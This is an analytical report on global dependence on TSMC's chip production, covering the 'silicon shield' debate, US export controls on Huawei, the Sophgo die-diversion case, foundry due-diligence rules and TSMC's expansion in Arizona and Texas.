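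Packaging plants in America would still need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would damage port capacity there and in Japan, so a second fab protects much better against a blockade of Taiwan than against a regional war.

Dependence on Taiwan's materials and people is harder to measure than dependence on its packaging lines. Bloomberg Economics lists lost access to Taiwanese materials as one reason chip production elsewhere would fall in a war. Pottinger argues that Taiwan depends on foreign engineers, and overseas fabs probably depend on Taiwanese engineers too. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, so an Arizona fab that lost contact with headquarters might keep running an established process but struggle to fix unusual faults or introduce the next generation. Taiwan's government also has an unofficial rule that TSMC must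 put its newest technology on the island first, so the overseas fabs use older technology. How long an overseas fab could run alone depends on its local stocks and staff, and is hard to know without trying.

### Does concentration make war less likely?

Many people in Taiwan think TSMC makes war less likely, and they call the company's dominance a "silicon shield". In one version of the argument, China will not attack because it would lose the chips too. In another, the United States and its allies will defend Taiwan because they cannot do without its chips.

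The loss estimates support the first version. China's GDP falls by 8.9% in the blockade scenario, nearly three times the American loss, and Bloomberg Economics attributes the damage from a blockade largely to chips. In 2024 its economists concluded from their $10 trillion cost estimate that the incentive to avoid a crisis is strong because the cost would be so high for everyone. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, raise the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine could do more than aircraft carriers to prevent a war over Taiwan.

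There is also some evidence for the second version. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the more the world's AI depends on Taiwan, the riskier coercion becomes and the more reason allies have to help. Something like this happened in 2026, though the help involved giving up gas, which is far less than fighting China. Simorre reports that Japan and South Korea apparently coordinated with Taiwan when it took gas cargoes meant for them, and that they had an interest in keeping its chip production going.

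Sceptics reply that governments will accept economic losses to achieve political aims, and their main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. American chip executives had doubted that Xi Jinping would damage China's economy by taking Taiwan. In February 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, told them that Russia had just shown countries would do such things. Xi has tied unification to the Communist Party's legitimacy. Pottinger thinks that chips are unlikely to be a primary factor for or against an invasion, and that Beijing does not yet fear a silicon shield, if one exists.

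A war would also badly damage China's economy even if Taiwan had no fabs. Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the Taiwan Strait, according to a CSIS study described in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026), and a war with the United States would end trade between the two countries. TSMC adds to deterrence only through the extra loss from chips. That loss is large in a blockade, but in the war scenario China's GDP falls only about two points further, even though China loses all its trade with the United States.

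Some Chinese nationalists see TSMC's importance as a reason to take Taiwan. Pottinger cites a 2021 video that lists the immediate nationalization of TSMC among the benefits. He thinks nationalization would fail because captured fabs would lose their Taiwanese workers, their foreign suppliers and their customers' trust. His reasoning is persuasive, but a government could still start a war in the mistaken belief that seizing the fabs would work. So far there is little sign that China's leaders believe this.

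Foreign dependence on Taiwan's chips can also cause friction with the countries that are supposed to help Taiwan. The Lowy Institute article warns that Taiwan's dominance may bring tariffs and pressure for concessions. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wants 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing moved to the United States. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns that the chip dominance protecting Taiwan could become a trap for the United States.

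The long peace does not settle whether the world's dependence on TSMC deters an attack on Taiwan. Swift complains that strategists credit deterrence whenever an attack doesn't happen, without studying why. China has increased its military pressure even as that dependence has grown, so the dependence has not prevented coercion short of war, though it may have prevented something worse.

Even a weak effect could matter, given the size of the losses. If the chance of war is 2% a year and a war costs $10.6 trillion, the expected loss is $212 billion a year. If new fabs abroad cut the cost of a war by a fifth but raised its annual probability to 2.5%, the expected loss would be the same. Nobody can measure the probability of war precisely enough to confirm or rule out such a change. Taiwan's government, which would suffer most from a war, has good reason to be cautious about moving the newest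 processes abroad.

Chip controls complicate the argument further, because the first version of the shield works only if China needs Taiwan's chips. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, argues that if the United States alone had AI powerful enough for a decisive military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do using only missiles. It therefore recommends selling Nvidia's chips to China and letting Huawei and other Chinese companies buy from TSMC, while banning exports of chipmaking equipment. Pottinger also wants to restrict equipment so that China stays dependent on imported chips, but he supports the blacklist that stops Huawei from buying from TSMC. They disagree about whether it is more dangerous to let China buy Taiwan's best chips or to leave it with less to lose if the fabs are destroyed.

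## Huawei and TSMC since 2020: a ban and a breach

Until 2020, TSMC made the phone and AI processors that the Chinese electronics company Huawei designed. A US regulation ended that business within four months, although the chips went from Taiwan to China. By 2023 Huawei was again getting chips from TSMC, through another company.

### How a US rule reached a fab in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. Companies need a licence to send goods under US jurisdiction to anyone on this list. American suppliers had to stop selling to Huawei or apply for licences, but TSMC could keep supplying it. Foreign-made goods were normally subject to the controls only if more than 25% of their value was controlled American content, and TSMC judged that its chips were below that threshold.

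BIS closed this gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which depends on the tools used to make a product. A chip with no American parts still counts as a direct product of American technology if the fab relies on American machines for an essential step. In May 2020 BIS applied this test to chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy finished chips from another designer, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, so in August BIS extended the rule to chips from any designer if the seller knew they were for Huawei.

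TSMC then needed an American licence to send a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese customer. The Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* cites an expert who described American technology as "contaminating" whatever it goes into. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the May rule and stopped deliveries in mid-September, when a grace period for existing orders ended. If TSMC had ignored the rule, the US government could have fined it or, in the worst case, cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software.

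Huawei lost access to TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which it had just started using for phones, and to the 7-nanometre process behind its Ascend AI accelerators. It could not get comparable chips elsewhere, because Samsung's fabs also use American machines. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, and its revenue fell by 29% in 2021. Other US restrictions, including one that cut off Google's phone software, contributed to that fall. TSMC lost a customer that had provided roughly 14% of its 2019 revenue, but the Global Taiwan Institute found that TSMC escaped financial damage because demand for its chips far exceeded supply.

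In October 2022 BIS extended the method of the 2020 rule from one customer to a type of product, requiring a licence to send any chip above certain performance thresholds to China, whoever the buyer was. The requirement covered foreign-made chips that were direct products of American technology. Nvidia could no longer sell its best accelerators to China, and Chinese designers could no longer have TSMC make chips of that class for them. A year later BIS tightened the thresholds because some chips below them were nearly as good for training AI models, according to the background section of its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS also put 13 Chinese organizations involved in developing such chips on the Entity List.

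By the end of 2023, a foundry had to know who its customer really was and how powerful the finished chip would be. It relied heavily on what the customer told it about both.

### Tools, dominance or consent

The US government's legal claim came from the use of American tools and did not depend on TSMC's market share. BIS states that making advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools, which is as true for Samsung in South Korea as for TSMC. A new leading-edge fab in Japan or Germany would come under the rule as soon as it made chips with American machines.

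But using American tools does not guarantee that a foundry will obey US export rules. SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses them too. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay more than $252 million for 56 unlawful shipments of equipment to SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). Under the direct product rule, SMIC needs a US licence to make advanced chips for Huawei, but in 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. China's government wants SMIC to supply Huawei, and the US government had already restricted SMIC's access to equipment, so SMIC had less to lose by breaking the rule than TSMC did. TSMC has American customers and needs a steady supply of American machines and service, and its government did not object to the rule.

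Taiwan consented in 2020 mainly by not interfering. It added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list only in June 2025, nearly five years after TSMC stopped deliveries to Huawei. The Global Taiwan Institute argues that Taiwan is giving up some control over TSMC in the hope that the United States will do more to defend the island. Taiwanese firms also get better access to American technology, and the controls hold back their Chinese competitors.

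Another host government might refuse. A 1996 European Union law forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, but many left Iran in 2018 anyway because they feared losing the American market more than breaking EU law. A foundry that depends on American tools and customers would face similar pressure, though a host government that had paid for half the fab might resist more strongly. The Global Taiwan Institute suggests that a future South Korean government could be less willing to follow US controls if Korean firms were losing ground to Chinese competitors.

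TSMC's dominance made the ban quick and easy to carry out, because the US government had to win over only one company, and that company had other customers waiting to take Huawei's place. A new foundry with half-empty fabs would find it much harder to give up 14% of its revenue. Still, more than one foundry can comply at once. When BIS tightened its rules again in November 2026, both TSMC and Samsung suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

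The rule therefore seems to have worked mainly because foundries depend on American tools, though consent was also necessary. New fabs in allied countries should weaken the rule less than the earlier model of independent refusals implies, because this dependence pushes every foundry towards the same decision. The rule would weaken much more if Chinese or other foreign toolmakers could equip an advanced fab without American machines. Countries that host toolmakers would then have to cooperate too, as they already do to some extent on lithography.

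### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and an accelerator may contain several. A ban in place since 2020 should have prevented Huawei from buying the die from TSMC.

TSMC had made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* describes Sophgo as an ally of Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency mining machines. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS that Sophgo had ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Japan Times (2025) carried a report, based on two unnamed sources,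 that Sophgo's chip matched the one in the 910B.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the US government told TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below.

BIS later explained why a foundry can miss this kind of deception. Customers may misstate what a chip can do, and contracts may bar the foundry from examining the design file. Even with the file, the foundry may find it hard to predict how the finished chip will perform. A customer can also have another company package the dies, so the foundry never sees the final product. The guidance at the time treated a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as suspicious, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limit.

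These problems only partly excuse TSMC, which might have asked more questions about an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars from a little-known designer. But such an order does not stand out at a company as large as TSMC. The wafers were worth roughly $500 million, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Moolenaar cites in his letter. That was about 0.3% of TSMC's combined revenue for 2023 and 2024, compared with 3% at a foundry a tenth of the size.

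The number of dies is less certain than the fact of the breach. Moolenaar writes of "millions", again citing SemiAnalysis, while Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, writes of "potentially millions". According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*, there was enough silicon for around a million Huawei processors with two dies each, or about two million dies. At $500 million, that is about $250 a die, which is very little for the central part of an AI accelerator.

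Huawei also needed memory from abroad. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025) describes a December 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, in which the chairman wrote that Huawei's flagship chip had apparently been made "in Taiwan and South Korea". If he is right, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips came largely from the supply chain that the controls were meant to keep Huawei from using.

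US law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. For $500 million in transactions, the maximum is $1 billion, the figure Reuters reported in April 2025. Export control fines of that size are rare. BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe* notes that the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 after shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. That fine was about 27% of the value of the drives. The Applied Materials penalty reached the legal maximum, but the shipments were worth only about $126 million.

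In early August 2026, nearly two years after the discovery, Moolenaar still described TSMC's $1 billion penalty as "potential". If BIS imposed it, the penalty would equal about 4% of TSMC's revenue for the first quarter of 2025. TSMC probably has more to fear from losing access to American tools or the trust of American officials.

### Making foundries check

In January 2025 BIS added 16 organizations to the Entity List, Sophgo among them, and issued what people in the industry call the foundry due diligence rule. It reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip for data centres, unless it can overcome the presumption. The original rule offered three ways to do so, which WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) sets out:

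- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and verifies the number of transistors in the finished product.
- An approved packaging company verifies the number of transistors.

The basic limit for the last two routes was 30 billion transistors, with higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. A transistor count is only a rough measure of performance, but BIS chose it because the foundry and the packaging company can check it between them. The foundry always knows which process generation it used.

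The approved list began with 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and MediaTek, and the rule also named 24 approved packaging companies. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can join either list. Other designers can count as "authorized" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry sends this information to BIS every quarter, along with the quantities sold. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave these designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for full approval. Those who apply later keep their authorized status for only 180 days.

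BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and those few serve many more designers and packaging companies. This is a practical benefit of concentration. Before 2025 TSMC was already the kind of hub that Farrell and Newman describe, but nobody was collecting the information that would have exposed Sophgo.

The rule determined which chips were restricted, but from the start it relied on another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, to require a licence for sending them almost anywhere in the world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A front company in Singapore or Malaysia might then have been able to receive advanced dies without a licence, as Warren complained in July 2026. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, which left companies to judge the risk for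 themselves.

Moolenaar raised the same problem in August, and Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper took his letter as a sign that Republicans were also growing concerned. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the due diligence rule. The gap may therefore have done little harm, though neither letter rules out another case like Sophgo's.

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts remote access to chips, formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and keeps the foundry presumption. It also gives designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in countries that need a licence for AI chips, which now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)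 notes that the location of a designer's ultimate parent can also matter, and that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for AI chips. BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and could still revise the details.

TSMC reacted within a day or so. According to two people cited in The Straits Times, it told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a US licence. Other affected work must generally use the older 28- or 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Staff must also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. These checks are the most likely to catch another front company, and they apply even when the order comes through a subsidiary in Europe, Japan or the United States.

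Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, reports that the new restrictions also threaten supplies of chips for harmless products, including phones, televisions and cars, because a 16-nanometre limit covers far more than AI accelerators. In South Korea, 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes concern that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business, because the route through approved packaging companies had let them handle third-country orders quickly.

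The concentration of chip manufacturing may have made the Sophgo breach larger but also easier to stop. One foundry's mistake gave Huawei enough silicon for perhaps a million accelerators, made on a better process than it could get in China. TSMC could offer a front company both excellent technology and plenty of capacity, while a smaller foundry might have had neither. But once TSMC knew about Sophgo, it could refuse the company at all its fabs. If there had been several independent foundries, Sophgo could have taken the same design to another after some months of rework.

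TSMC responded to the breach faster than the US government did. It stopped supplying Sophgo within weeks and applied the November 2026 rule almost at once. But a source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until that rule took effect, 25 months after TechInsights found the die. Reuters could not verify how those chips were made, and some of the orders may have been legal. With only one foundry involved, a decision was easy to apply once the US government had made it.

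### What China makes for itself

Huawei and SMIC do not publish how many AI chips they make, and the best-known figures are forecasts from 2025. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. The reported plan for the whole Ascend range was up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock.

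Kessler had a reason to make the controls look effective, and Huawei has reasons to set ambitious targets, so the truth may lie between their figures. By either figure, the TSMC dies were a large addition. Two million dies are enough for a million two-die accelerators, which would be five years of output at Kessler's rate, and are more than Huawei planned to use in all of 2026. Some of the accelerators in these forecasts probably contain TSMC dies, in which case SMIC's own output is lower than the totals.

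Huawei is still short of chips. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next accelerator by three quarters and admitted that supply could not keep up. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that two new chips, the 960DT and the 960PR, will launch in the first and third quarters of 2027 respectively. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei still trails Nvidia's best chips but is developing its own memory and connecting many processors in large clusters to compensate. That could reduce its dependence on South Korean memory as well as on TSMC.

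The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2026), reported in April that another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, was in line to take over some of SMIC's work on Huawei's AI chips. A second Chinese producer outside the reach of US controls would matter more for governability than a second TSMC site in Arizona. Yet procurement documents that FDD (2026) examined in June showed that China's military was still buying Nvidia chips while using a growing share of Huawei's. FDD attributes the Nvidia purchases to a lack of domestic alternatives for high-end computing.

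The ban redirected demand to this separate supply chain and may have sped up its growth. Before 2020 Huawei sent its most advanced designs to TSMC, and SMIC had no comparable Chinese customer for a 7-nanometre process. After the ban, Huawei needed SMIC to succeed and could bring it money, engineers and large orders. The November 2026 rule will probably have a similar effect on the Chinese designers who have just lost access to TSMC.

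The usual reply is that China was already trying to become self-sufficient. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, put Chinese subsidies to the chip industry at $15 billion a year and noted that China's share of world chip capacity had grown from almost nothing in 2000 to 20% in 2020. The government launched its national chip investment fund in 2014, five years before the US put Huawei on the Entity List. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Only the first round clearly came before the main US restrictions, so the later increases could reflect either China's existing policy or a response to the restrictions.

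According to Khan, 65% of an initial $12.7 billion in spending went to fabs, 17% to chip designers and only 8% to equipment and materials. This split is consistent with a government that wanted its own fabs but expected to keep buying foreign machines. US controls gave the government a much stronger reason to replace those machines too.

China's government and its companies also wanted different things. The government sought self-sufficiency before 2020, but Huawei chose TSMC and apparently went to considerable trouble to get TSMC dies again in 2023. Other Chinese designers stayed with TSMC for as long as they could. This is good evidence that the ban sped up Chinese companies' work, even if it changed the government's aims very little. Without the ban, Huawei could have placed unlimited orders at the world's best foundry, so the ban has almost certainly deprived Huawei of more computing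 power so far than it has added to SMIC's output. That could change if Chinese foundries overcome their equipment shortage.

Like Stratechery, Khan wanted to keep China dependent on imports by restricting chipmaking equipment but broadly permitting chip exports for peaceful commercial uses. US policy has moved partly in this direction. In January 2026, BIS (2026) ended its presumption of denial for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider licences for China case by case. In November, it made foreign foundries harder for Chinese designers to use. But China will depend on imported chips only if its government also lets them in.

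## Moving leading-edge production to the United States

When the US government cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, it depended on a foreign company's fabs and on Taiwan's willingness to cooperate. It has since used subsidies, and later the threat of tariffs, to bring some of TSMC's fabs to the United States. The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a fact sheet on a trade deal with Taiwan, puts the American share of world wafer fabrication at 37% in 1990 and less than 10% in 2024.

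### What TSMC is building in Arizona

The largest project is TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC had committed $165 billion to it by 2025 and added $100 billion in July 2026, for a total of $265 billion. Chen (2026), in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, counts 12 fabs and a research centre in the enlarged plan. The 12 probably include packaging plants, because the earlier plan had six fabs and two packaging plants, and TSMC's chief executive, Wei, said the new money would probably pay for "four or more" fabs and packaging plants combined (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He declined to give a firm schedule, because progress depends on the market and customer orders.

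| Plant in Arizona | Process | State in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometre | running | since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometre | built, installing machines | third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2-nanometre and A16 | under construction, machines due from September 2027 | probably 2028 |
| Fourth fab | 2-nanometre and A16 | site preparation | no firm date |
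| First packaging plant | advanced packaging | applying for permits in January | probably 2028 or later |

TSMC names its processes below 2 nanometres in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A16 is a 1.6-nanometre process. The two dates marked "probably" are estimates based on the construction schedule.

The first fab works well. Its 4-nanometre process is a refinement of the 5-nanometre one, so it can already make Blackwell processors. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the fab's defect rate was almost equal to Taiwan's. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that it was contributing to profits by July. This answers a common doubt about whether TSMC could reproduce its results with an American workforce. The schedule has been less dependable, as TSMC first planned to open the second fab in 2026,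 postponed it to 2028, and has since brought it forward to 2027.

Packaging is further behind, and AI processors made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for it. The American packaging company Amkor broke ground on a plant near Phoenix in October 2025 and planned to start production there in early 2028. It may open before TSMC's own packaging plant nearby. So for at least another year, the Arizona site will do little for AI developers if Taiwan is blockaded.

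Production abroad also costs more. 张 reports that TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026, and by three to four in the next few years. On revenue of about $176 billion, two points equal about $3.5 billion. This figure includes fabs in Japan and Germany, and TSMC can pass some of the cost on to customers. The cost is modest compared with that of a war, which could reach trillions, though so far the overseas fabs would offset only a small part of that loss.

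### How much will move

In July 2025 TSMC said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona once the site was complete. It repeated the figure in January 2026. An analyst asked when Arizona would reach that share, and Wei said TSMC was speeding up but did not name a year. TSMC gave no new percentage when it added $100 billion in July. The 30% therefore remains a long-term plan, and Arizona does not yet produce any 2-nanometre chips.

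Reaching 30% will take a lot of building because the total is growing so fast. An analyst on the July call recalled a TSMC chart showing 2-nanometre capacity growing by around 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei replied that the number was now bigger. At 70% a year, capacity in 2028 would be 2.9 times (1.7²) the 2026 total, and 30% of that is 0.87 of the 2026 total. So to reach 30% in 2028, Arizona would need almost as much 2-nanometre capacity as the whole company had two years earlier, and it will probably only start making such chips that year. A date after 2030 seems more likely.

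Taiwan is getting most of the new plants, 13 compared with five or six planned abroad, not all of which are in Arizona. On 1 July 2026 Trump said TSMC would double its Arizona project and that the American share of chipmaking would reach 50%. TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026) reports that Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and that the United States could never build that many. Plant counts are a crude measure because plants differ in size, but Kung's claims are much closer to TSMC's published plans than Trump's are.

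Even 30% of the capacity could matter a great deal for AI in an emergency, because accelerators used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025 and more could be made on wafers meant for phones and laptops. But this margin is disappearing, and by the time Arizona has 30% of the capacity, accelerators may require more than that. TSMC said that accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025, and forecast that this revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year through 2029, compared with 25% for the company as a whole. If the share was 18% in 2025 and accelerator revenue grows 56% a year, the share would reach 18% × (1.56/1.25)⁴, or about 44%, in 2029. Accelerators' share of wafers is lower than their share of revenue, which includes packaging.

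Arizona is also behind Taiwan in technology, although the gap is narrowing. TSMC began 3-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before the planned start in Arizona. For 2-nanometre chips the gap should be about three years. AZ Big Media reported that Wei said in October 2025 that TSMC was preparing to speed up Arizona's move to 2-nanometre and more advanced processes because of demand for AI. The delay hurts AI less than phones, because accelerators tend to use a process that phone makers adopted earlier. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, uses a 3-nanometre process.

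### Intel, Samsung and Texas

TSMC's Arizona fabs spread production geographically but leave it with the same company. Intel and Samsung could change that. Intel makes chips on its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona, but mostly for its own products. Samsung has built a fab in Taylor, Texas, and in July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips to be made there. Both fabs put a second supplier under American jurisdiction without involving another host government, which makes them unusually attractive to Washington. But Samsung is headquartered in South Korea, whose government also has authority over it.

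Neither will replace TSMC quickly. Wei told investors in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab needs one to two years after construction to reach full production. A customer also has to design its chip for a particular process, which he said takes two or three years for the most advanced processes. These difficulties are real, though Wei has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving.

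Packaging may be easier to split among companies. Intel offers an alternative to CoWoS called EMIB, which joins chips through small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. When asked in July whether EMIB was a threat, Wei said that TSMC's packaging shortage was limiting its customers' growth and that he welcomed alternatives because they would help TSMC sell more wafers. If Intel took 20% of the packaging market and left TSMC with 70%, the concentration index would fall from 8,100 to no less than 5,300 (70² + 20²). Intel packages chips in New Mexico, so processors made in Arizona could be packaged there instead of in Taiwan.

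TSMC itself is considering Texas, though the plan is still at an early stage. It has applied for local tax breaks on a $22.6 billion project in Brazos County, which would make chips at 2 nanometres or better from 2031, according to Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. The application includes $14 billion for tools and equipment, mostly in 2030, and a workshop to make masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern. Making masks on site would remove one small reason to depend on Taiwan. Mencinger (2026), in *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*, reports that further expansion in Arizona is on hold while TSMC considers the Texas plan.

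Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build a chip complex called Terafab in the county next door. Its first phase would cost more than $16.8 billion, and Intel joined in April 2026 to contribute design, manufacturing and packaging expertise, according to Zhang (2026), in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*. In October Wei confirmed that TSMC was discussing working with Terafab, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Musk and TSMC disagree about who would run it. Musk wrote on 7 October that his companies would build and operate the complex and that TSMC might sublease part of it. Eight days later Wei said that any such fab "has to be run by TSMC". Chen (2026), in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*, calls this non-negotiable for TSMC.

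Who runs Terafab would affect how governments can monitor its chips. Under the foundry due diligence rule, the US government collects information when a foundry makes chips for another company. If TSMC ran part of Terafab, it could check customers and refuse orders, as it does now. A company that designed its chips, made them in its own fab and installed them in its own data centres would have no outside customers to report. If those data centres were in the United States, it would also have no exports to license. The US government could still demand records, but it would need a different law to do so routinely.

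### The agreement of January 2026

Subsidies got the first Arizona fab started. The Trump administration has relied more on tariffs, and in January 2026 it reached a deal with Taiwan that ties the two countries' chip trade to investment in America. The signatories were the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, which do the work of embassies because the two governments have no formal diplomatic relations. The US Department of Commerce lists two main commitments on Taiwan's side:

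- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment by Taiwanese companies.

Taiwan has agreed to provide credit guarantees to help its chip supply chain move abroad, which means it will cover lenders' losses if borrowers cannot repay. TSMC hardly needs a guarantee, since it held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. Smaller suppliers of chemicals, parts and services might, and their presence near TSMC's Arizona site would make it less dependent on materials and expertise from Taiwan.

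In return, the United States capped its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and offered chipmakers an exemption from Section 232 tariffs, which a 1962 trade law lets the president impose for national security. A Taiwanese company building new chip capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of Section 232 tariffs during an approved construction period. Once the project is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times.

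Suppose a company builds a fab in the United States that can make 20,000 wafers a month. During construction, it can import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month without duty. Once the fab opens, it can import 30,000 and make 20,000 there. The duty-free supply to American customers therefore stays at 50,000 when the quota falls, but 40% of it now comes from the American fab. To sell more without paying duty, the company has to build more capacity there.

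Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wants to move 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to the United States. That is much more than the 40% in the quota arithmetic, which covers only chips for American customers. The fact sheet does not mention Lutnick's target, and Taiwan's chief trade negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, said in February 2026 that it was impossible. TSMC's plans support her view, since even the completed Arizona site would have only 30% of the company's newest capacity.

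The pressure the quotas create depends on how high a broad US chip tariff would be, and the quotas are worth nothing if the government never imposes one. A high tariff would also raise costs for American AI companies, which have few other places to buy chips, so the threat may be more useful than the tariff itself. In January TSMC's Wei gave other reasons for the company's investments, saying that overseas decisions followed customers' needs and required some government support. Those customers are mostly American and would pay the duties, so their needs are hard to separate from the tariff pressure.

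### Taiwan's power to hold technology back

Taiwan's government can also influence how much production moves. Large investments abroad need approval from the economy ministry, and a 2025 amendment to the Statute for Industrial Innovation lets the government refuse an investment that would harm national security or economic development. The government owns about 6% of TSMC and requires the company to keep its newest technology in Taiwan. Officials used to call this rule N−1, meaning that a fab abroad had to be at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. Since late 2025 they have described it as N−2, or two generations behind. These numbers come from officials' statements about how they review applications, not from the statute.

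The N−2 rule is ambiguous because it depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to start volume production of its 1.4-nanometre process, A14, in Taiwan in 2028, around the time the third Arizona fab should start making 2-nanometre chips. If A16, which comes between the two, counts as a generation, Arizona would be two generations behind. But TSMC treats A16 as an enhancement within its 2-nanometre family and describes A14 as the next full step. By that count, Arizona would be only one generation behind, and the plan would break the rule. The same ambiguity applies to 3-nanometre production in Arizona in 2027. Taiwan's government can therefore apply the rule strictly or leniently without rewriting it, which is useful when it is under pressure from Washington.

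Even without the rule, TSMC would probably have kept its newest process in Taiwan so far. Wei said in April that the company gives priority to land in Taiwan for each new process because production has to work closely with research and development, which is based there. The rule would matter more if the research centre in Arizona grew enough for TSMC to launch a process there, or if American customers insisted on getting the newest chips from an American fab from the start.

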